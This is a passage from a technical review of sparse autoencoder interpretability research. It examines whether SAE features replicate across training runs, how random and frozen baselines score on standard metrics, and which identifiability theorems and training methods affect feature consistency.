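The strictly frozen SAEs lose much of their reconstruction quality. The frozen decoder also loses more on causal editing than is apparent from the raw scores, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 by preserving all the other facts while failing to change the chosen one. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance in the activations and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder in the table keeps only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's advantage over 0.5. On Llama and on a later layer of Gemma, even fully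 trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the editing test could hardly distinguish them from frozen SAEs.

The probing results support the headline claim better. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, even though its directions stayed fixed during training. Korznikov and colleagues sampled those directions to vary in the same way as real activations, but the probing score was still 0.669 with completely random directions. The researchers suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

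Overall, the results don't show that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons on each measure, with three seeds per SAE. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. With so few seeds, some of the differences that weren't significant may still be real.

### Which half of the SAE does an explanation score test?

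An explanation score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder restricts what a feature adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder can still learn which passages should activate the feature. A frozen-decoder SAE with a good explanation score may therefore have learned a great deal.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant null model, because it makes the pattern of activity itself mostly random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. On average, then, the scores in this experiment distinguished learned activity patterns from random ones. They were less reliable for judging a single feature, because a researcher who accepted every feature above 0.7 would also accept about 30% of those with random encoder weights, which is a high false positive rate.

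Korznikov and colleagues also found that some of the best-scoring features from their baselines seemed abstract, such as one for words about kindness and good character. They picked these from the top scorers, so the examples show that such features can occur, but not how common they are.

### How much can a soft-frozen direction learn?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves room for a feature to turn a long way towards something useful. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows

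$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{s} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f},$$

which also has length 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine similarity with the start is 0.8, and its similarity with the useful direction is 0.6. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with $\mathbf{f}$. A soft-frozen feature can do far better than that, so it is a poor example of a feature that has learned nothing.

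Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that an arbitrary direction lies within the permitted range of any starting direction. A soft-frozen feature will therefore almost never point exactly along a given ground-truth feature, but the calculation does not rule out the partial alignment of 0.6.

Now suppose that a second run also learns $\mathbf{f}$, but from another start $\mathbf{s}'$ at right angles to both $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{f}$. The similarity between the two runs' features is

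$$(0.8\,\mathbf{s}+0.6\,\mathbf{f})\cdot(0.8\,\mathbf{s}'+0.6\,\mathbf{f}) = 0.36.$$

A value of 0.36 is about half the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two features would not count as a match in a replication test based on directions. Yet their encoders could make them active on exactly the same passages, and then one description would explain both equally well. The 0.36 was calculated for an idealized case, not measured in real SAEs.

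Even small movements of the decoder directions can raise scores substantially. Under a tighter limit, Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction, so none could turn more than about 18 degrees. Explained variance was 0.691, compared with 0.430 for a strictly frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and the causal editing score was 0.681, compared with 0.562. Allowing this movement closed about 60% of the gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE in reconstruction and 75% in editing.

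Ordinary SAEs also improve a lot before their directions change much. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions at that point were still close to where they started. Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that an SAE can do well on standard measures by slightly adjusting random directions, without finding the model's true features. But the small adjustments may contain much of what the SAE has learned. The soft-frozen results fit both interpretations, so they are weaker evidence against standard measures than the frozen-encoder results.

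### Does replication disappear when the model is random?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested replication directly with a randomly initialized GPT-2, using the same SAE architecture and training settings as for the trained model. They call this their dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a large share of the trained GPT-2's features remained stable, while the stable share for the random model collapsed, leaving mostly unstable features, even though detection scores could still be high.

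This result is stronger evidence that stability collapses than that scores stay high. High scores on the detection test are easy to get from any model, because a judge that always answered yes would score about 0.86. The fuzzing results from Heap and colleagues are better evidence that scores stay high, though for different models.

Features for single words can fail to reappear in another run even though every run sees the same words, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features. If most of the structure in a random model consists of separate tokens, an SAE cannot give each token its own feature, and different runs may learn features for different tokens. This explanation would also fit the trained GPT-2, where unstable features often responded to word fragments. The experiment was not designed to test it and covers only one architecture.

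### Scores based on labelled concepts

Some measures of interpretability do fall when the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used images that people had already labelled, including photographs of birds with labels for attributes such as breast pattern. Instead of asking for a description of each feature, they started from a labelled concept and looked for up to three features that were active on the right images. Their *MATCHScore* averages the agreement over all concepts, using

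$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of activating images that have the label and $R$ is the share of labelled images that activate at least one of the chosen features.

A feature could pass this test by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the background in which a bird usually appears. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator change one attribute and keep everything else the same, for example by turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one. The features for "spotted" should become active and the features for "solid" should become inactive. Their *TAPAScore* is

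$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

the average change in activity for the added attribute minus the change for the removed one. If the "spotted" features became active in 50% more of the images and the "solid" features in 30% fewer, the score would be 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. MATCHScore was clearly lower in both control conditions, and TAPAScore was almost zero. Three existing measures did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from the controls, and one of them was higher for the untrained SAE. MATCHScore also needs a null model, because a wider untrained SAE has more features and therefore gets more matches by chance. When they compare dictionaries of different widths, they subtract the untrained SAE's score.

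These are easier null models than a random language model, because an untrained SAE has not been fitted to anything, whereas the SAEs in the experiments on random Pythia models were fully fitted to those models' activations. Klotz and colleagues did not test their scores on an image model with random weights, and did not study language models. Their method also needs labels, so it cannot assess a feature for a concept that nobody has annotated. Like an explanation score, each of their scores uses features from a single run.

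## Why can different sets of features describe the same model?

Many dictionaries may reconstruct a model's activations about equally well from a few active features, and the random seed then determines which one a training run produces. The features in all of these dictionaries can have accurate descriptions, because each description only has to fit a feature in its own dictionary.

### When is there only one possible dictionary?

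Suppose an SAE's dictionary has a feature for French text with direction $\mathbf{f}$, a feature for legal text with direction $\mathbf{l}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{f}$, and a feature for French legal text with direction $(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{l})/\sqrt{2}$. The SAE can then reconstruct the vector $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{l}$ exactly with two different sparse codes. One activates the French and legal features at strength 1 each, and the other activates only the French legal feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$.

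The *spark condition* rules out such ties. As Song and colleagues define it, a dictionary $\mathbf{A}$ meets the condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes with at most $k$ active features,

$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}' \;\text{ implies }\; \mathbf{z}=\mathbf{z}'.$$

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. Otherwise, some set of $2k$ or fewer directions has a weighted sum of zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same vector. In the French example the spark is 3, so the condition fails for $k=2$.

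Song and colleagues combine this condition with a uniqueness theorem by Hillar and Sommer, which guarantees that a collection of codes called the *witness set* exists. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and exactly reproduce the vectors made from the witness set, using at most $k$ features for each vector, they must contain the same directions. Only the order, length and sign can differ.

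A TopK SAE meets the spark condition if, for every sparse code, decoding it and then encoding the result returns the original code. The encoder maps each vector to only one code, so if two codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder could not recover both.

Two TopK SAEs must therefore agree if they reconstruct perfectly, pass the round-trip test and see enough data. TopK guarantees the right sparsity, but real SAEs fall short on the rest. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The data requirement is even further out of reach, because the witness set in the theorem contains

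$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

codes. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, that is about $10^{363}$, while the GPT-2 SAEs trained on a billion tokens. Researchers can measure reconstruction and round-trip errors, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the witness-set assumption from real activations. Calculating the spark directly is no easier, since *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

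SAEs can still agree when these conditions fail. In Song and colleagues' small synthetic test, TopK SAEs did well with only 50,000 examples, whereas the theorem's witness set for 16 features, with three active at a time, would contain 940,800. The theorem proves that SAEs can agree even when features outnumber dimensions, but it doesn't establish how closely two real SAEs will agree.

The spark condition limits $k$ to at most half the number of dimensions, because the spark cannot exceed the number of dimensions plus one. The activation vectors in Pythia-70M have 512 dimensions, so the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on it reached this limit at $k=256$. Only 3.4% of the features in those SAEs were stable, compared with 64.2% at $k=64$ and 55.7% at $k=128$. Inactive features explain part of the drop, since 69% of the dictionary was never active, but even among the active features only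 about 16% were stable.

Other proofs of recovery also need strong assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a proof by Cui and colleagues that requires extreme sparsity and ground-truth features whose directions never have a positive dot product. Related concepts in a language model may well have similar directions, which would violate the second assumption.

### The same directions with different activity

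In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries never uniquely determine the codes, even if every run learns the same directions. For any encoder used with such a dictionary, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

In the French example, one run might represent French contracts with the French and legal features, while another uses only the French legal feature. The French feature's description would be "French text" in the first run and "French text that isn't legal" in the second. Both descriptions could get a detection score near 1.

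Nelson and colleagues propose a weaker requirement than the spark condition that researchers can check on a trained SAE. For some small $\delta$, the decoder $\mathbf{D}$ must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le \|\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

for every code $\mathbf{z}$ whose active features all come from two codes that occur in the data. A small $\delta$ means that these features are nearly at right angles, so one group can't easily stand in for another. If the features also occur in varied enough combinations, the codes are nearly unique.

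Nelson and colleagues also blame two common design choices. Since activations can't be negative, SAEs often learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. SAE encoders also choose the active features in a single, almost linear step, which may be too simple to find the best code. Modified SAEs that address these problems were more stable and had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs, which suggests that some of the disagreement between runs is avoidable.

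### What happens when the dictionary is the wrong size?

Researchers don't know how many features a real model has, but they can choose the number in synthetic data. Song and colleagues first gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 ground-truth features. It recovered them well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77.

Recovery averages the best match for each of the 80 ground-truth features, while agreement averages over all 160 features in the SAE. The SAEs filled the spare features with near-duplicates, which differed between runs. A near-duplicate of an easily described feature will usually be easy to describe too, so explanation scores would not reveal the problem.

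Song and colleagues then gave an SAE only 80 features to represent 800 ground-truth features. Recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. An SAE this small has to merge or leave out most of the ground-truth features, and different runs make different choices. The missing features can't lower the average explanation score, because researchers score only the features in the dictionary.

Even the 0.60 overstates how similar the runs are. In a nearly identical experiment with vectors of 20 numbers, recovery was 0.742 and agreement was 0.621. By a rough calculation, random directions in 20 dimensions would give about 0.67 for recovery and 0.55 for agreement. The SAEs had therefore learned something, but with so few dimensions, much of their agreement would occur by chance.

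### Why do rare features suffer most?

Words have very uneven frequencies, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 ground-truth features into ten clusters of 80 and made the first cluster ten times as common as the last. They then counted how many of an SAE's 80 features went to each cluster. If $p_i$ is the probability of cluster $i$, the number was roughly

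$$D_i \approx 80\,\frac{p_i^{1.34}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.34}}.$$

This formula gives about 36 features to the most common cluster and fewer than two to the rarest, a ratio of 22 to 1. An SAE can therefore have spare features for common concepts and far too few for rare ones, which fits the higher similarity of frequent features in Pythia-160M.

Giving the SAE the right number of features does not solve the problem. Korznikov and colleagues made vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 ground-truth features, with about 20 active in each vector, and trained SAEs with the same number of features. They tested four SAE designs, including Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

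| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features occurred equally often, the three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. When some features occurred more often than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

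Reconstruction can be so good with so few correct features because some features are much more common than others. Their frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. We calculate that the most common 9% of the features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Finding the remaining features would barely reduce the training loss.

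Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. TopK also scored highest on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the ground truth was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

The advantage does not appear on real activations. On GPT-2, TopK and BatchTopK had almost identical shares of stable and unstable features. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with frozen parts stayed competitive on Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that TopK's success in their synthetic test comes from the simplified data. The 7–9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of features a real SAE recovers, though it is still good evidence that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee recovery.

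### Different directions in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can also contain the same information in directions that don't match. Suppose one run learns the three axes of ordinary space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1).$$

These vectors also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so both sets span the whole space. The cosine between an axis and a tilted vector is either −1/3 or 2/3. Every feature's best match therefore has a cosine of about 0.667, and a study using the usual threshold of 0.7 would find no matching features between the two runs.

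Both sets can represent the same data. The first run rebuilds the vector (5, 5, 2) from the axes with strengths 5, 5 and 2, and the second rebuilds it from tilted features with strengths 3, 3 and 6. Each feature's activity varies across passages, so a language model can look for a description that fits it. A good description of a feature in one set is not evidence that the other set is wrong.

Sparsity can settle the choice if the data clearly favour particular directions. If most vectors lay along a single axis, the first run would need only one active feature for each. The second run couldn't represent (1, 0, 0) at all, because it would need a negative strength.

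Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity among the unstable features of GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the features' directions occupy, using the *effective rank*,

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Big),\qquad q_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the directions extend along each of their main axes. If they extend equally along $r$ axes and no others, the effective rank is $r$. In groups of equal size, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 times the number of dimensions for unstable features and 0.80 to 0.81 times for stable ones. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones.

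They then tested whether different runs used the same subspace. If $\mathbf{P}_a$ projects onto the main axes of the unstable features in run $a$, and the columns of $\mathbf{X}_s$ are the unstable directions in run $s$, the share that the first run's axes capture is

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{P}_a\mathbf{X}_s\|^2}{\|\mathbf{X}_s\|^2}.$$

Axes from one run captured the unstable directions of another run almost as well as those of their own run. Some of this overlap is expected by chance because the axes span a large subspace. A random subspace with 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length.

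Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on one run to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions. It worked nearly as well on other runs. Its $F_1$ score levelled off between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a recognizable part of the space, even though the individual features do not reappear in other runs.

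### Can this ambiguity produce unstable features?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by building ambiguity into synthetic data. They made 100 ground-truth features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 pointed in unrelated directions, while the last 20 all lay in one plane. They generated each vector by adding eight features and trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Even so, the part of the dictionary that corresponded to the plane spanned subspaces that were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

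Rotation within the plane can't explain the 0.25 by itself. If each run learned even four features in the plane, spaced 90 degrees apart, every feature would be within 45 degrees of one from the other run, giving a cosine of at least 0.707. The learned features probably also have components outside the plane, or the SAEs learn very few features in the plane.

In GPT-2, rotation is a more plausible explanation. The dictionary has roughly 1,500 unstable features, and a random direction in 450 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with the closest of that many others. Two runs could therefore fill the same subspace without any of their features matching. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results support this mechanism but do not prove that it causes every unstable feature.

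They also found traces of the planted features in the reconstruction errors. They selected inputs on which only one unstable feature was active, added its contribution back to the error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the ground-truth features than the SAE's own directions were. The method relied on knowing how many features were in the plane, so it can't yet recover features from a real model.

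### What if a concept isn't a single direction?

Some concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve rather than one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call such shapes *concept manifolds* in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found smooth arrangements for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved the model's activations along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, its output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

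An SAE can represent a curve in several ways. In *capture*, a small group of features spans the subspace that contains the whole curve, and the same group is active at every point. In *shattering*, different features cover different stretches of the curve. In *dilution*, a mixture of the two, many features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

Different runs could shatter the same structure into different features. Suppose a model arranges the twelve months evenly around a circle, and an SAE covers them with three features. One run might have features for January to April, May to August and September to December. Another might have March to June, July to October and November to February. Each feature has an accurate description, but the second set is rotated by two months, or 60 degrees, so the highest cosine similarity between features from different runs is only 0.5.

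If four features each covered three months, turning the set by 45 degrees would give each feature a cosine of 0.707 with its partner. The features would then count as matches, although each would cover only half of its partner's stretch of the circle.

To test when capture occurs, Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when $k$, the number of active features, was about four, which was also the number of shapes the researchers allowed in the sparse mixture. Song and colleagues found a similar best value of $k$ for single directions.

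In Llama, none of the five SAE designs captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as Bhalla and colleagues added features well beyond the number of dimensions each shape needs. To represent years, most SAEs used some features that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. A description such as "years ending in 7" could score well without showing that the feature is one piece of a larger shape.

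Bhalla and colleagues argue that instability should be expected if there are several equally good ways to divide a curve. This is a plausible inference, since their experiments examine how SAEs divide concepts but not whether the division changes with the seed. Their grouping results reveal a problem for studies that compare directions, because features that covered the same shape often had dissimilar decoder directions. The researchers identified the groups better from which features were active together.

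### Do features in crowded regions return less often?

Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours are more stable across runs than isolated features. They had expected the opposite. If runs disagree because some regions allow many choices of direction, we might expect features with close neighbours to be less stable, since every run would have to find an isolated feature.

They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens for each setting. They left out features with a match in only one of the two other runs and those that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million test tokens. For each remaining feature, they calculated six statistics from a single run and measured how well each statistic ranked stable features above unstable ones, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

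| Statistic | Score by itself |
|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest features | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 |
| Average activation when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| How often the feature is active | 0.610 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 |

*TopK SAEs with 64 active features, from Lim and colleagues.*

Removing crowding lowered the combined score from 0.869 to 0.837, so it adds some information that the other measures lack. Removing average activation had a slightly larger effect, and removing activation frequency had none. Crowding also predicted stability about equally well for rare and common features, so it isn't just a measure of frequency.

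One possible explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts that get many features in every run, while isolated features arise by chance from a particular initialization. This fits the synthetic results, in which common clusters received more than their share of the dictionary. But activation frequency is a weak predictor here, so importance would have to mean more than frequency.

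Crowding may also make accidental matches easier. If a second run learns many directions in the same region, one of them may pass the threshold without being the same feature. On the circle of months, for example, four features are enough to guarantee a match for any direction.

Most crowded features that return in other dictionaries seem to have real counterparts there rather than accidental matches. Lim and colleagues compared the activity of matched features and found the strongest agreement among crowded features, where accidental matches should be most common. The median correlation was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. When they required a correlation of at least 0.5 with both matches, the six statistics predicted stability as well as before. After they randomly rotated the other dictionaries, crowding no longer predicted which features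 had the closest matches.

These results are evidence against the idea that close neighbours make a feature unstable, but they don't rule out ambiguity within a shared subspace. Crowding measures a feature's distance to ten neighbours, while effective rank measures how many dimensions a whole group of features occupies, so the unstable features in GPT-2 could share a subspace of 450 dimensions and still be far apart.

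Both patterns appear in GPT-2. Crowding was the best single predictor at layer 6, with a score of 0.698, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the shared subspace at layer 7. The two studies used different dictionary sizes and training text. Measuring crowding and effective rank in the same SAEs would show whether the isolated features are the ones that fill the shared subspace.

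## Does replication show that a unit is real, and does its absence show that it is not?

The answer to both questions is no, although replication is still useful evidence. Separate runs can produce the same false feature because their shared training method leads to it, and they can miss a true feature because it is rare. How much this matters depends on what "real" means.

### Four meanings of "real"

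A feature that is active on the names of antibiotics may be *present in the data*, meaning that the text contains antibiotic names and the feature picks them out. It may be *represented by the model*, if the activations for antibiotic names differ from those for other words in a way an SAE can detect. It may be *used by the model*, if changing the activations along the feature's direction changes the model's predictions about antibiotics. Or it may be *the uniquely correct unit*, if no equally good description of the model groups antibiotics with painkillers or divides them by type.

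A feature can be real in some of these senses and not others. The single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks are present in both the data and the activations, but an untrained network has not learned to use them. Two dictionaries can also divide the same activity differently and both contain features that the model uses, in which case neither is uniquely correct.

Comparing SAEs trained from different starting weights is most informative about uniqueness. If they keep learning the same antibiotics feature, something in the activations or the training method favours it over the alternatives. But the comparison doesn't change the model's activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the feature.

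### What should researchers expect of SAE features?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity, mainly for practical reasons. If a feature that someone uses to steer a model disappears under a new seed, the steering result may depend on the seed. Circuits built from unstable features have the same problem. Many projects also reuse the same public SAEs, so the quirks of one run can affect many studies.

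They accept that, for a one-off study with an established SAE design, longer training may be a better use of computing time than this measurement, as long as the researchers acknowledge the missing comparison as a limitation. They also warn that consistency is "not a substitute for faithfulness", meaning that a consistent explanation can still misdescribe what the model does.

Paulo and Belrose think SAEs provide a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They point out that the SAE's training loss has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. They see the search for features as a search for useful categories, which researchers can divide further. On this view, an orphan feature can be valuable even though it has no counterpart in another SAE.

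Leask and colleagues' advice to choose the dictionary width that suits the task fits this view. A researcher who wants to find all punctuation needs a broader feature than one who wants only commas, and no single dictionary has to be best for both. The advice works well when a task has a measurable outcome, but it helps less when someone wants a complete inventory of what a model might do.

These positions are more compatible than they sound. Paulo and Belrose argue against uniqueness, while Song and colleagues argue that stable parts make even a merely useful decomposition more useful.

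Gerasimov and colleagues suggest looking for stability in subspaces instead of individual features. If different runs fill the same subspace with different features, the subspace may replicate even though the features do not, and researchers can compare subspaces without deciding which set of features is correct. But a subspace can be too large to explain. The one Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 has hundreds of dimensions, and no short phrase could describe everything in it.

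### How can runs agree on something false?

If two SAEs that start from different random weights agree more than expected by chance, the agreement must come from something they share. They share the model's activations, but also an architecture, a training loss and, in most studies, the order of the data. Their agreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that it comes from the activations.

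In the extreme case, a researcher could give every run the same random dictionary and freeze it. Every decoder direction would have a perfect match in every other run, so every feature would have a reappearance probability of 1, although none of the directions came from the model.

Runs can also agree on false features without being forced to. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained two TopK SAEs on synthetic data made from 512 ground-truth features in 256 dimensions. Features that were more similar across the two SAEs tended to be closer to a ground-truth feature (correlation 0.625). But each SAE also had about 15 rarely active features that closely matched features in the other SAE and resembled no ground-truth feature. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions almost never match closely, so unless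 the SAEs shared a starting point, training must have led both to the same false features.

In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) report a more widespread shared error. They trained SAEs with ten seeds on synthetic data with 100 ground-truth features in 80 dimensions. The table gives average similarities under one-to-one matching.

| SAE design | Between runs | To the ground truth |
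|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

For the first three designs, the runs resembled one another more than they resembled the truth. If each run had found part of the truth and made independent errors, we would expect the opposite. Random directions would be about equally similar in both columns, so chance doesn't explain the difference either. The runs must have shared some errors, as in the topic models that Magsarjav and colleagues studied.

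Agreement between runs tracked recovery of the ground truth more closely in the small synthetic test by Song and colleagues. Their ReLU SAEs' similarity to the ground truth rose to 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63, and the similarity between runs rose and fell with it. They therefore propose agreement as a proxy for recovery when the ground truth is unknown. In both tests the SAEs had as many features as the data, so the right dictionary size does not guarantee that agreement reflects recovery.

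### What else improves when agreement rises?

Several training methods make SAEs more consistent across training runs. A method can produce this agreement directly, so greater consistency is stronger evidence that the units are real if the SAE also improves on something the method was not designed to improve.

*Mutual feature regularization*, the method that Marks and colleagues propose, rewards agreement explicitly. It trains several SAEs together and adds a penalty to their loss. For two SAEs, the penalty is

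$$\alpha\,(1-\text{MMCS}),$$

where MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity between their dictionaries and α sets the penalty's weight. The method also restarts SAEs that have too many inactive features. Agreement between SAEs trained this way no longer counts as independent replication, just as two witnesses who have compared notes no longer count as independent.

The synthetic data provide better evidence for the method. There, the SAEs recovered more of the ground truth and the group of shared false features disappeared. The results on GPT-2 are mixed. Reconstruction error fell from 0.00160 to 0.00132 with six active features, but rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114 with 30.

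When Marks and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model's prediction loss was lower with the new method at all five sparsity levels. But the lowest loss was still 9.37. The intact model's loss was 3.12, and guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8. These SAEs had trained on only two million tokens and lost most of the information the model needed, so the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained SAEs.

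Archetypal SAEs have stronger supporting evidence, although it comes from image models. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds each decoder direction from a fixed set of 32,000 cluster centres, allowing small deviations. On DINOv2, agreement between runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance stayed at about 89%. The 0.93 is not impressive by itself, because every run uses the same centres. The shared starts that Brzozowski and Chung tested had a similar effect on ordinary TopK SAEs. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorization, also reached 0.93 but explained only 55% of the variance.

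Fel and colleagues also tested whether single features could detect known objects. They made collages of four objects each and trained SAEs with as many features as there were kinds of object. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.94 for archetypal SAEs and 0.81 for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine kinds of object and 80% with 20, so the improvement is larger than it looks. Clustering alone scored 0.77, so the cluster centres don't explain the gain.

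In another test, they compared the dictionary with the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to choose between classes. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses a feature. With 32,000 features on a vision transformer, the average best similarity was 0.50 for the most flexible archetypal SAE and 0.29 for TopK. But with 512 features on another image model, the same archetypal design did worse than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get them to reconstruct the activations competitively.

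*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces group bias adaptation, a way to train SAEs that controls how often features are active. It divides the features into groups with different target frequencies. During training, it lowers a feature's offset if the feature is active too often for its group and raises it if the feature is almost never active. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, SAEs trained this way reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and were more consistent across three seeds.

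For their main consistency comparison, Chen and colleagues used only the top 0.3% and top 0.05% of features (roughly 200 and 33 in a dictionary of about 66,000), ranked by their highest activation or by how far it stood out from their usual activity. In three of the four comparisons, SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity were more consistent than those trained with group bias adaptation. Without the restriction to top features, group bias adaptation still gave a larger share of features with a cosine similarity above 0.9 across runs than TopK did, but that comparison left out the SAEs trained with a penalty.

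Chen and colleagues also prove that a version with a single group recovers every ground-truth feature if the data follow their statistical model. One condition limits how often features occur together. If there are $n$ ground-truth features, the share of any feature's occurrences that also contain a particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1% for 10,000 features. Diseases and their symptoms, or countries and their capitals, probably occur together much more often.

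Ordered SAEs, the method of Wang and colleagues, must reconstruct the activations as well as possible from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on. In the synthetic test above, the ordering increased similarity to the ground truth much more than similarity between runs, as we would hope from a method that finds true features. But in a second synthetic test, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as other designs and reconstructed the data less well. On Gemma-2-2B, their average agreement was lower than that of Matryoshka SAEs, and only the features early in the order agreed better.

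Other changes more clearly trade reconstruction for stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained one GPT-2 dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, the unstable share of features fell from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. Changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but made reconstruction much worse. By contrast, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better reconstruction, almost no inactive features and more agreement between seeds. Its method fixes the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. This constrains the relationship between the two vectors but doesn't determine the feature's direction, so it doesn't guarantee agreement between seeds.

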